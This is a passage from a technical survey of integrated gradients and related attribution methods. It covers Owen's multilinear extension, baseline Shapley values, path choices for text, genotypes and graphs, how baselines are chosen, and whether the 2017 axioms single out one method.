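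Someone who trains a network on binary data makes this choice without noticing. If the features are answers such as "has a fever" and "has a cough", the training data contain only corners of the square. The networks ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 2) give the same output at every corner, and so for every possible patient. Implementation invariance permits their attributions to differ because the networks are different functions on the square, but the difference in attributions comes entirely from inputs that cannot occur.

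### Owen's multilinear extension

One extension has a special status. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined it for cooperative games, in which a function v gives the value v(S) that each group S of players can achieve. The multilinear extension agrees with v at the corners of the cube and is linear in each variable separately. Its formula is

f(p) = sum over all S of v(S) · (product of p_j for j in S) · (product of 1 − p_j for j not in S)

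If each player j joins independently with probability p_j, then f(p) is the average value of the group that forms. For AND, the only group with a non-zero value contains both players, so f = p1·p2.

Owen's theorem says that player i's Shapley value is the integral of f's slope along the diagonal:

φ_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂p_i(t, t, …, t) dt

This is the integrated gradients formula applied to f, with all zeros as the baseline and all ones as the input. The proof, which Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out in formulas, is short. At the point (t, …, t), the slope in p_i is the average amount by which player i's arrival raises the value, when each of the other players is present with probability t. A particular group S of s other players is then present with probability t^s · (1 − t)^(n−1−s). Integrating this from 0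 to 1 gives

s!·(n − 1 − s)! / n!

which is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The integral is therefore the average over all orders, as in Shapley's definition. One can picture the players arriving at random times between 0 and 1. At time t each has arrived with probability t, and every order is equally likely.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has enough income and either a guarantor or collateral. The multilinear extension is p1·(p2 + p3 − p2·p3). Its slopes on the diagonal are 2t − t² for income and t − t² for each of the others, and they average ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. Income gets the most because every approval requires it.

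### The baseline Shapley value

For a model, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The resulting Shapley value is called the baseline Shapley value, and it is the counterpart of Shapley–Shubik cost sharing.

Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both integrate along the diagonal of the same cube, but they use different functions on it. *Greedy PIG* (2023) writes integrated gradients in this form, with one coordinate per feature that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a photograph with a black baseline, integrated gradients at t = ½ uses the gradient at a single image, the photograph at half brightness. The baseline Shapley value uses an average over many images, where each pixel is equally likely to be black or at its original brightness.

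Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree when the model is linear in each feature separately, because the model is then its own multilinear extension. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) states this result. Ward and colleagues show that the methods also agree for sums of functions of single features and products of two features. The methods disagree for x1²·x2. At (2, 3), integrated gradients gives 8 to x1 and 4 to x2, while the baseline Shapley value gives 6 to each.

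The baseline Shapley value needs no gradients, so it satisfies all six axioms of 2017 for every function, including those with jumps. The table compares the results for the models with jumps, using a baseline of (0, 0). The "jump shared" column uses even smoothing for the slanted thresholds and Generalized Integrated Gradients for the others.

| Model | Input | Integrated gradients | Jump shared | Baseline Shapley value |
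|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (⅔, ⅓) | (1, 0) |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| x1 if x2 ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | (1, 1) | (½, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

In the second row, x1 alone reaches the threshold of 1.5 and x2 alone does not, so changing x2 never changes the output at any corner, and its baseline Shapley value is 0. Lowering the threshold to 1 would change the baseline Shapley values to (½, ½), because x2 alone would then reach it. The smoothed result would stay at (⅔, ⅓).

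The third row favours the baseline Shapley value. The two conditions play the same role in the rule, and the input meets both, but Generalized Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to one of them, and which one depends on the scale of measurement. Ward and colleagues note that re-expressing a feature on a nonlinear scale leaves the baseline Shapley value unchanged but can change the result of other path methods. If we record √x1 instead of x1, the first condition becomes √x1 ≥ 0.707, and the rule makes the same decisions. The straight path now crosses this threshold at t = 0.707, after the threshold for x2, so all the credit moves from x2 to x1. A tree makes the same predictions whether it is given income or its logarithm, so this dependence on scale is a weakness for explaining trees. In practice, Ward and colleagues average over many baselines, which evens out some of these all-or-nothing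 results.

### The cost of evaluating the corners

Evaluating all 2ⁿ corners is impractical for more than a few dozen features, so most users estimate the average from a sample. Sampling each feature with probability t produces groups whose sizes cluster around t times n, and it leaves very small and very large groups almost unexamined. Liu and colleagues sample the sizes more evenly and correct for this with weights. By default they use five sampled groups per feature, and their experiments include a dataset with 121 features. (They explain a model's overall accuracy instead of a single output, but Owen's formula applies to both.)

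Trees allow Shapley values to be calculated exactly. A leaf contributes its value only if the input meets every condition on the path to it, so its contribution is a product with one factor per feature. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure, which several other kinds of model share. When features are present independently with probability t, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so one multiplies n factors instead of adding 2ⁿ terms. The integrand is then a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical rule, integrates it exactly using n/2 (rounded up) specific values of t. On a survival analysis problem with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

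Li and colleagues use the multilinear extension to obtain gradients for trees. A tree's output has zero slope in its raw inputs but a nonzero slope in the probability that a feature is present. Their algorithm, TreeGrad, computes the latter slopes for all features in time proportional to the number of leaves. They represent absent features by averaging over the tree's branches, weighted by how much training data went down each. Averaging a feature's slope along the diagonal gives the corresponding Shapley value, with numerical errors up to 10¹⁵ times smaller than those of Linear TreeShap, an earlier fast algorithm.

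Li and colleagues also leave the diagonal. They adjust the probabilities step by step to find a set of features that raises the output when present and lowers it when absent, and they rank the features by the slopes collected along the way. This ranking did significantly better on tests that insert or delete the top features. The method deliberately gives up linearity. Li and colleagues prove that any linear method compresses 2ⁿ outputs into n numbers, so there are pairs of feature sets that it cannot compare on this criterion more reliably than a coin toss.

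### Demand monotonicity and the min function

The baseline Shapley value also satisfies demand monotonicity, which integrated gradients can violate, as the cost-sharing section showed. The function min(x1, x2) shows the reason more clearly. With a zero baseline:

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (4, 3) | 3 | (0, 3) | (1½, 1½) |

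On the path to (1, 3), x1 is the smaller feature throughout, so the output equals x1 and x1 gets all the credit. On the path to (4, 3), x2 is smaller, so x2 gets all the credit. Raising x1 from 1 to 4 therefore triples the output but reduces x1's attribution from 1 to 0.

Both answers are defensible. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature that limits the output along the whole path, which at (4, 3) is x2. Sundararajan and Najmi find this intuitively reasonable. The baseline Shapley value splits the credit equally, because neither feature can raise the output alone. (For the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives ½ to each feature, because the output is zero unless both are present.) A user who reads an attribution as a reward for a high value will find the integrated gradients answer perverse. Generalized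 Integrated Gradients behaves the same way on trees. For the rule "x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5", x1 gets all the credit at (0.7, 0.8) and none at (1, 0.8).

The methods also run the model on different inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that dimmed photographs are more realistic than ones with some pixels blacked out. Ward and colleagues make the same point about tabular data. If two features are strongly correlated, the data lie near the diagonal, far from the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ward and colleagues compared the methods on data with varying amounts of missing values, and the Shapley attributions were less consistent than those from the straight line. They explain this by the corners being in regions where the model had seen little data.

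Part of this comparison reverses when the features are binary, because every corner of the cube is at least a possible set of answers and every point inside it is impossible.

### Text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", but the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and computes with these. One can therefore run integrated gradients from baseline embeddings to the actual ones and add up the attributions of each token's numbers. Completeness holds under the same conditions as before. But nearly all points on the path are not embeddings of any token, and training did not determine what the model does at those points.

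Integrated gradients can therefore give different attributions for the same AND function of text. Suppose two models embed "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and one then computes e1·e2 and the other e1·e2². They give the same output for every text, but their attributions are (½, ½) and (⅓, ⅔). This doesn't violate the original implementation invariance axiom, because the models are different functions of the embeddings, but the axiom fails for someone who wants to explain how the output depends on the words. Rotating or rescaling the embeddings of each token doesn't cause this problem, because straight lines remain straight.

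*Jacobian Scopes* gives an example in which, at intermediate points on the path, the attribution is often highest for words such as "and" that have no bearing on the prediction. It concludes that integrated gradients works when the path stays close to the data, but performs poorly on large language models while requiring about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own method, Semantic Scope.

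One response is discretized integrated gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path through the embeddings of real words. It moves each position in the text separately, so the words at an intermediate step may not make sense together. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes this variant among the methods it tests for explaining text classifiers.

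Another response is to use a token from the model's training as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with a model trained to fill in masked words, for which the mask token has come to represent missing information. The paper describes the path from mask to word as a series of states on which the model was trained, but this is true only of the two ends. The model was never trained on a vector 40% of the way between them. Models that predict the next word have no such trained baseline, and the paper argues that all-zero embeddings and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs for them.

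### A route through real genotypes

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, address the same problem in genetics. Their network predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up an embedding for that count. No embedding exists for half a copy, so integrated gradients is undefined on the genotypes and has to run on the embeddings.

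Their path goes from a healthy person's genotype to the patient's through the genotypes of other people in the training data. The method links each person to those with the most similar genotypes, finds the shortest route through these links, and integrates the gradient along a straight segment between each pair of neighbours. The changes in output over the segments add up to the total change, so completeness holds. To stop the route from changing a variant that is the same at both ends and then changing it back, Niwarthana and colleagues allow only waypoints that match the ends at every variant where the ends match each other. This condition is demanding because the ends match at about 1,040 variants on average. When no such route exists, the method uses a single straight segment.

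The paper measured the normalised gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output. With 50 steps per segment, the gap was 0.008 for the paper's path and 0.011 for the straight line. Methods that change one variant at a time while holding the rest at the patient's values had gaps of 0.29 to 0.38. More steps would not close these gaps, because the variants interact.

The straight line satisfies completeness almost as well as the route through real genotypes, but it gives a different explanation. The two paths' rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41. Gradients on the straight line were 2.5 times as large on average, and their variance from step to step was nearly ten times as high.

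Niwarthana and colleagues tested both methods on simulated patients whose disease depended on 30 known variants. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.02. When the variants interacted and the training set had 2,000 people, their method scored 0.57 and the straight line 0.31. When each variant acted independently, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. With 200 people, about the size of the real dataset, the scores for interacting variants fell to 0.19 and 0.11. Niwarthana and colleagues warn against treating the rankings from the real data as identifying particular variants.

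With their path, implementation invariance fails because the result depends on the embeddings, as it does for text. Symmetry preservation also fails, because the path may change two interchangeable variants on different segments.

### Graphs

A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each node has a list of features, which the model combines with the features of its neighbours. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the straight line with the shortest paths through the graph from a distant node to the node being explained. At each step along a path, the method multiplies the difference between the two neighbouring nodes' features by the gradient at the earlier node. It then adds up the results over all steps and all shortest paths.

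They acknowledge that completeness fails when there are several shortest paths, and they replace it with "path-wise completeness", under which the attributions add up to the change in output summed over the paths. With two shortest paths, the total would be twice the change. But their proof wrongly treats the sum over steps as an integral, even though the step between two neighbouring nodes cannot be made smaller. Suppose each node has one feature, the output is its square, and the features along the only shortest path are 0, 1 and 2. The output rises by 4, but the steps contribute 1 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2, which the method then divides by the length of the path. Path-wise completeness therefore fails even with a single path.

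Sensitivity(a) fails for the same reason, although the paper lists it among the axioms that hold. On a path with a single step, from a node with feature 0 to one with feature 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the gradient at the start is zero, so the only feature gets no credit.

On four artificial graphs with known answers, the method identified the important nodes better than integrated gradients with three baselines. It also did better on two of three real citation networks. The test there measured how much the model's confidence fell after the top-ranked nodes' features were set to zero, so it has the weaknesses of removal tests described earlier.

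## How the baseline enters completeness

Completeness sets the sum of the attributions at F(x) − F(x'), so the baseline x' determines how much there is to divide. It also affects the division, because the path starts there. For F = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), three baselines give three different answers:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Total to divide | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) |
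| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

With the baseline (0, 1), only x1 changes, so it gets all of the attribution. With (−1, −1), the output falls from 1 to 0 halfway along the path and then returns to 1. The slopes with respect to x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1 and average zero, so both features get zero attribution. Completeness holds in every row, so it gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

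The baseline matters even for linear functions, where each attribution is the coefficient times the input's change from the baseline. In the investment example from the first section, a zero baseline gives $105,000 to the first investment and $10,000 to the second. If we instead compare the investor with someone who put the same $100,000 into the first but only $500 into the second, the attributions are $0 and $5,000, so the second investment now has the larger attribution.

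### Why completeness needs a baseline

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that requiring attributions to add up to the output F(x) itself, with no baseline, conflicts with the dummy axiom. Suppose a model returns the same nonzero number c for every input. The output depends on no feature, so the axiom requires every attribution to be zero, but the attributions would have to add up to c. With a baseline, they have to add up to c − c = 0, so the conflict disappears.

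Gradient times input has an implicit baseline in a ReLU network without biases, although it seems to be a counterexample because it adds up to the output. Such a network always returns zero for an all-zero input, so it cannot compute a non-zero constant, and F(x) equals F(x) − F(0).

The proof shows only that a quantity must be subtracted from F(x), and that for a constant model that quantity must equal the constant. The model's output at a baseline input meets this condition, and so does its average output over a set of inputs, which expected gradients subtracts.

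Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that if a model depends on a single feature j, completeness and dummy require that feature to get f(x_j) − f(x'_j) and the others to get zero, where the baseline x' is fixed in advance. Linearity extends this result to sums of such functions. For these models, methods that satisfy all three axioms can give different attributions only if they use different baselines.

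### A baseline with a score near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline has a score near zero. The attributions then sum to approximately F(x), so a user can read them as a division of the output itself. They report that a black image meets this condition for image models, but this is not true of all image models. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, gave a black image to DETR, a network that locates objects in photographs, and the network still returned boxes and class scores. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave classifiers images that look empty to people, such as plain colours and noise, and found confident predictions for most of them. If a black image scores 0.3 for "bird" and a photograph scores 0.9, the photograph's attributions sum to 0.6 rather than 0.9.

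Cui and Fan conclude that one should choose the baseline by its input values and accept whatever outputs it produces. A detector returns box coordinates as well as class scores, and it would be very hard to find an input that brings them all to zero. Cui and Fan favour black because its pixel values are zero, but many programs subtract the average colour before passing an image to the network, and an all-zero input is then grey.

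A score of zero also leaves the division open. For F = x1·x2, every baseline of the form (0, b) has an output of zero, and the attributions at (1, 1) are

((1 + b)/2, (1 − b)/2)

The attributions are (0, 1) for b = −1, (½, ½) for b = 0, and (2, −1) for b = 3. Any split that adds up to 1 is possible.

To address this problem, the 2017 paper also requires the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal. Its example of a baseline that fails this requirement is an image of a microscope, slightly altered so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With this baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant could show traces of the microscope. An unaltered picture of a microscope would probably have the same effect, since its score for "elephant" should already be close to zero. Another adversarial baseline is a copy of the elephant photograph with changes too small to see, chosen to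 bring the score to zero. The attributions would then divide the whole score according to those changes.

It is harder to check that a baseline represents an "absence of signal" than to check its score. Sundararajan and colleagues accept both a black image and an image of pure noise, but prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so an all-zero embedding represents the limiting case of an unimportant word.

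### Logits and probabilities

Whether a baseline is neutral also depends on whether the user explains the probability or the logit, the score that the sigmoid function σ converts into that probability. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the input a logit of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982.

| Logit at the baseline | Probability at the baseline | Total for the logit | Total for the probability |
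|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.482 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 8 | 0.964 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 12 | 0.982 |

Moving the baseline from −4 to −8 increases the logit total by half but hardly changes the probability total. The 2017 paper defines F as a number between 0 and 1, so a reader following its advice would choose one of the last two rows. Someone who applies the same advice to the logit would choose the first row, where the classifier is undecided.

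With more than two classes, a logit of zero has no fixed meaning, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding x1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but by linearity it adds x1 − x'1 to feature 1's attribution for each logit.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) defines a neutral input as one on the decision boundary, where the classifier does not favour any class. A positive attribution then means that the feature moved the input towards the predicted class. In medicine, the sign could show whether the size of a brain region counts as evidence of disease. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks one as the baseline for each input.

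This definition fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. A boundary usually contains infinitely many points with the same output, like the baselines (0, b) above, so the algorithm needs another criterion to choose among them. Choosing the nearest point would be risky for photographs, because it may differ from the input only by the kind of invisible change just described. Morasso and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

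### Features that equal their baseline value

A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero attribution, so a black baseline gives zero to every black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose colour may identify it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show the same effect on the black parts of a killer whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

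In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, although such a reading would be fatal.

Changing the baseline can move all the credit from one pixel to the other, even when both baselines have the same score. Suppose a network detects a dark pixel beside a bright one by computing F = (1 − x1)·x2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The input (0, 1) gets the highest possible score, 1. A black baseline, (0, 0), scores 0 and differs from the input only in x2, so the attributions are (0, 1). A white baseline, (1, 1), also scores 0 but differs from the input only in x1, so the attributions are (1, 0).

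The method divides up the change in output between the baseline and the input, so a feature that did not change receives zero. That feature can still be relevant. In the example, brightening the neighbouring pixel raises the score only because the first pixel is dark.

### What each baseline assumes

The blind spot has led researchers to propose many alternatives to black, each representing a missing feature differently. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee discuss several. The maximum-distance baseline gives each pixel the permitted value furthest from its actual one, so no pixel can match its baseline value. But the resulting image resembles a negative of the photograph and contains much of the same information. A blurred copy of the image represents missing information as missing detail. It gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, since blurring barely changes them.

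A baseline of random noise doesn't favour a particular colour or fine detail, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance. If the baseline is instead the photograph with weak noise added, it almost equals the input, so there is almost no difference in the model's output to divide among the pixels.

Other baselines come from data. The average of the training inputs is a common choice, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it can be highly atypical. For example, the average of many photographs is a blur, and the average of a yes-or-no feature usually falls between the two values. A single training example is a real input, but its own content affects the comparison. A counterfactual baseline is the input altered to remove the evidence for the class.

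| Baseline | What a missing feature looks like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or another single colour | That colour | Gives zero to pixels of that colour |
| Maximum distance | The opposite extreme | Contains an outline of the input |
| Blurred copy | The local average | Gives little credit to smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Any value, all equally likely | Unlike real images; chance matches |
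| Average input | The typical value | May resemble no real input |
| Training example | The value in another real case | Depends on which case |
| Counterfactual | The value it would have without the class evidence | Someone has to generate it |

### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, draws baselines at random from a distribution, usually the training data, and averages the integrated gradients. If X' is the random baseline, feature i gets

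EG_i = E[IG_i(x, X')]

where E denotes the average over the distribution. For each baseline, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(X'). Averaging these sums gives a total of F(x) − E[F(X')], so the method compares the output with the average output instead of the output at one input.

In the table at the start of this section, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1) gave the attributions (½, ½) and (1, 0). If each baseline has probability ½, the expected gradients are (¾, ¼). They add up to 1, as completeness requires, because the output is 1 at the input and 0 at both baselines.

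Lundstrom and colleagues restated the axioms for random baselines in 2022. Implementation invariance, dummy and linearity carry over unchanged, as does affine scale invariance, which the next section discusses. The others need new wording:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to F(x) − E[F(X')].
- **Sensitivity(a).** If the baseline can differ from the input only in feature i, and E[F(X')] differs from F(x), then feature i gets a non-zero attribution.
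- **Symmetry preservation.** Two interchangeable features with equal input values get equal attributions if swapping their baseline values leaves the distribution of X' unchanged.
- **Non-decreasing positivity.** If moving any feature from any of the possible baselines towards the input never lowers the output, no attribution is negative.

Expected gradients satisfies all of these under the same conditions on F as integrated gradients. The result (¾, ¼) is consistent with symmetry preservation, even though x1·x2 treats its features alike and both equal 1, because the baselines are not symmetric. Swapping the values in (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is not one of the possible baselines. If we add (1, 0) and give all three baselines equal probability, the attributions become (½, ½).

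Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), the baselines (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give attributions of (0, 0), so the average attributions are also (0, 0). The average baseline is the point (0, 0), which gives attributions of (½, ½). The attributions total 0 in the first case and 1 in the second because the function's average output over the two baselines is 1, while its output at the average baseline is 0.

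Averaging over baselines also weakens the blind spot, since a pixel rarely matches every baseline, but does not always remove it. In a linear model with coefficients w_i, the average attribution of feature i is w_i·(x_i − E[X'_i]), so a feature equal to its average baseline value gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for a black and a white baseline. This gives the sensible answer (½, ½) on the dark-and-bright example, but in a linear model it is the same as using a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero.

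The user still has to choose the distribution, and it should match the comparison they want. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30% risk of default for one applicant, while the average prediction is 10% for all applicants and 4% for those the lender approved. With all applicants as baselines, the attributions explain a difference of 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. With approved applicants as baselines, they explain a difference of 30 − 4 = 26 points, a more useful comparison for someone who wants to know why the lender refused. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a similar choice in particle physics, where Bardhan and colleagues found that averaging over background events can give more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

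*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives some baselines more weight than others, based on a "fitness score". By default, it uses six baselines: black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two random images. If the weights add up to 1, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs. But if the weights depend on the model, linearity can fail, because two models and their sum may each use different weights.

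Random baselines also make the computation less exact, because the usual procedure draws one baseline and one point on its path for each gradient evaluation. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that expected gradients converged to completeness more slowly than integrated gradients as the number of samples increased.

### Comparisons on photographs and text

In 2020, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee also ran an early comparison of these baselines on 1,000 photographs that the network Inception V4 had classified correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either an average value or blurred values, and measured how far the logit of the correct label fell. Training images and uniform noise were among the best baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels. When they removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about the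 same, and only slightly better than random. They did not name a best baseline, and wondered whether uniform noise would do better still in a test that replaced pixels with uniform noise.

A linear model shows why attributions with baseline b might do better on a test that replaces features with their values in b. Replacing feature i with b_i lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − b_i), which is the feature's integrated gradients attribution with that baseline. The attributions therefore rank the features in the best possible order for this test, and a different baseline may rank them in a worse order. Picard and colleagues prove the case where b is zero.

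They found the same dependence in neural networks. They scored more than 15 attribution methods for the classifier ResNet50 with a deletion test on over 2,000 photographs, and varied what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. A good result on one deletion test may therefore mean only that the baseline resembles the replacement.

Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among the 11 replacements they studied. Those that removed more of the information a network uses produced images less like its training data. They generate a better replacement for use in such tests, an image for which all the values entering the network's last layer are zero. This image looks very different from one network to another, which supports their view that what counts as empty depends on the model.

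Newer methods can look better than they are if the comparison uses only one baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight-line path of integrated gradients with one that adds coarse structure before fine detail. It reports DiffID, the gap between insertion and deletion test results (higher is better), for the classifier ResNet18 on 500 photographs.

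| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Spectral path |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.314 |

With an all-zero baseline, the spectral path scores more than twice as high as integrated gradients, but the difference nearly vanishes when the baseline is a blurred copy of the input. The paper reasonably interprets this as evidence that the new path is robust, but a user of integrated gradients could get most of the improvement by changing the baseline.

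The choice of baseline seems to matter less for some text models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared all-zero, mask, padding and average embeddings for a model that detects agency, the extent to which a text expresses purposeful action. All four performed similarly on tests that remove or keep the top-ranked words, and the paper adopted zero embeddings. This result comes from one kind of classifier, which may not have the problems with zero embeddings that the previous section described in large language models.

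### Baselines for medical images

In medical images, a low pixel value can be a sign of disease. For example, doctors measure pressure along the oesophagus to see whether it contracts normally, and in some disorders the normal pressure pattern is missing. An all-zero baseline then matches the input where the evidence is. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore require that the baseline, besides having a neutral score, be a plausible medical image and lie close to the input. An image of the same patient without the disease would meet all three conditions.

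No such image normally exists, so they generate one in two ways. One method compresses the image into a short code with an autoencoder, adjusts the code until the classifier classifies the image as healthy, and then decodes it. The other adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model set to produce healthy images, without using the classifier.

They compared baselines on three datasets in which annotations mark the diseased region. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside this region, so lower is better.

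| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average over 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The generated baselines did best overall, although a blurred copy slightly beat the autoencoder on chest X-rays. Even with the best baseline, at least 60% of the attribution fell outside the marked region. The comparison has to be with the same patient, because a random healthy person's image gave 0.83, 0.94 and 0.75. Averaging over 50 generated versions instead of using one made little difference.

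Geiger and colleagues support the approach with two theorems. They first prove that if the baseline differs from the input only in the diseased region, all the attribution falls within that region. This follows from the blind spot, since every other pixel matches its baseline value and gets zero. They also prove that the attributions differ from those of the ideal baseline by at most a constant times the distance between the two baselines. A closer baseline therefore has a smaller maximum error, but its actual error can be larger. For a model that returns x1, with input (1, 1) and ideal baseline (0, 1), the distant baseline (0, 50) gives the ideal attributions, (1, 0), while the much closer baseline (0.2, 1) gives (0.8, 0).

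Giving zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline can also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs partly by the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. If the generated healthy image used as the baseline still contains the drain, the drain's pixels get zero attribution, although the network relies on them. Scoring the attributions by their overlap with the diseased region would reward this result. Picard and colleagues describe a related problem with a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model used to fill in the background puts back more snow, so the feature the network relies on is not removed. They conclude that the replacement used in tests should not depend on the image, whereas Geiger and colleagues recommend baselines that do.

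Geiger and colleagues also took the attributions for the all-zero baseline, erased everything outside the marked region, and ran deletion tests on what remained. If the classifiers relied mainly on that region, their confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any dataset. They suggest that the altered images may have been too unfamiliar, or that the classifiers may have used information from elsewhere in the image. They therefore rely on overlap scores instead of deletion tests. But if the classifiers did use information from elsewhere, some of the attribution outside the region was correct, and the overlap scores penalise it.

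For microscope slides of tissue, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, take baselines from real slides of the opposite class. To explain why a slide was classified as a tumour, they sample patches from slides without one. They also change the output that the method explains. Instead of a logit, they use the squared distance between the logits at the current point and those at the baseline:

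D(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x')‖²

D is zero at the baseline, so by completeness the attributions sum to D(x), which is never negative. As a result, they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered a logit. For a model with the single logit 2·x1 + x2, input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients gives (2, 1), and reversing the sign of the logit gives (−2, −1). The contrastive version gives (6, 3) in both cases.

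Vu and colleagues tested the methods by starting with patches from the opposite class and replacing them with the slide's own patches, highest-ranked first. The score measures how soon the classifier reaches the correct label. On breast cancer slides with the classifier CLAM, the contrastive method scored 0.950 and integrated gradients 0.891. Both used the same baselines, so the improvement came from explaining a different output. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, scored 0.893.

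## Is integrated gradients the only method that fits the axioms?

Even with a fixed baseline, the axioms favour integrated gradients over other methods only if no other method satisfies them. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that together would imply this:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. Among path methods, only the one that uses the straight line preserves symmetry.

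Both claims are false as stated, and the 2017 paper itself mentions one exception. Every path method satisfies the four axioms, so an average of several does too. The baseline Shapley value is the average over all paths that change one input feature at a time, and it also preserves symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that it takes too much computation, since following a single ordering of the pixels of a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 calls to the network, but none of the axioms limits computation.

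Mixtures of integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value also satisfy all six 2017 axioms, at least for smooth functions. For x1²·x2 at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (8, 4), the baseline Shapley value gives (6, 6), and an equal mixture gives (7, 5). In 2020 Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledged that infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation when features are continuous.

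Lundstrom and colleagues therefore interpret the first claim more generously, to mean that every method satisfying the four axioms is an average of monotone path methods. This version would still exclude many methods, but it is also false.

### A loop that satisfies the four axioms

The 2017 paper does not prove the first claim. It cites Friedman's theorem and remarks that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline at zero. But the theorem assumes that costs never fall and shares are never negative, and neither assumption holds for networks. If attributions can be negative, nothing rules out paths on which a feature's value reverses direction between the baseline and the input.

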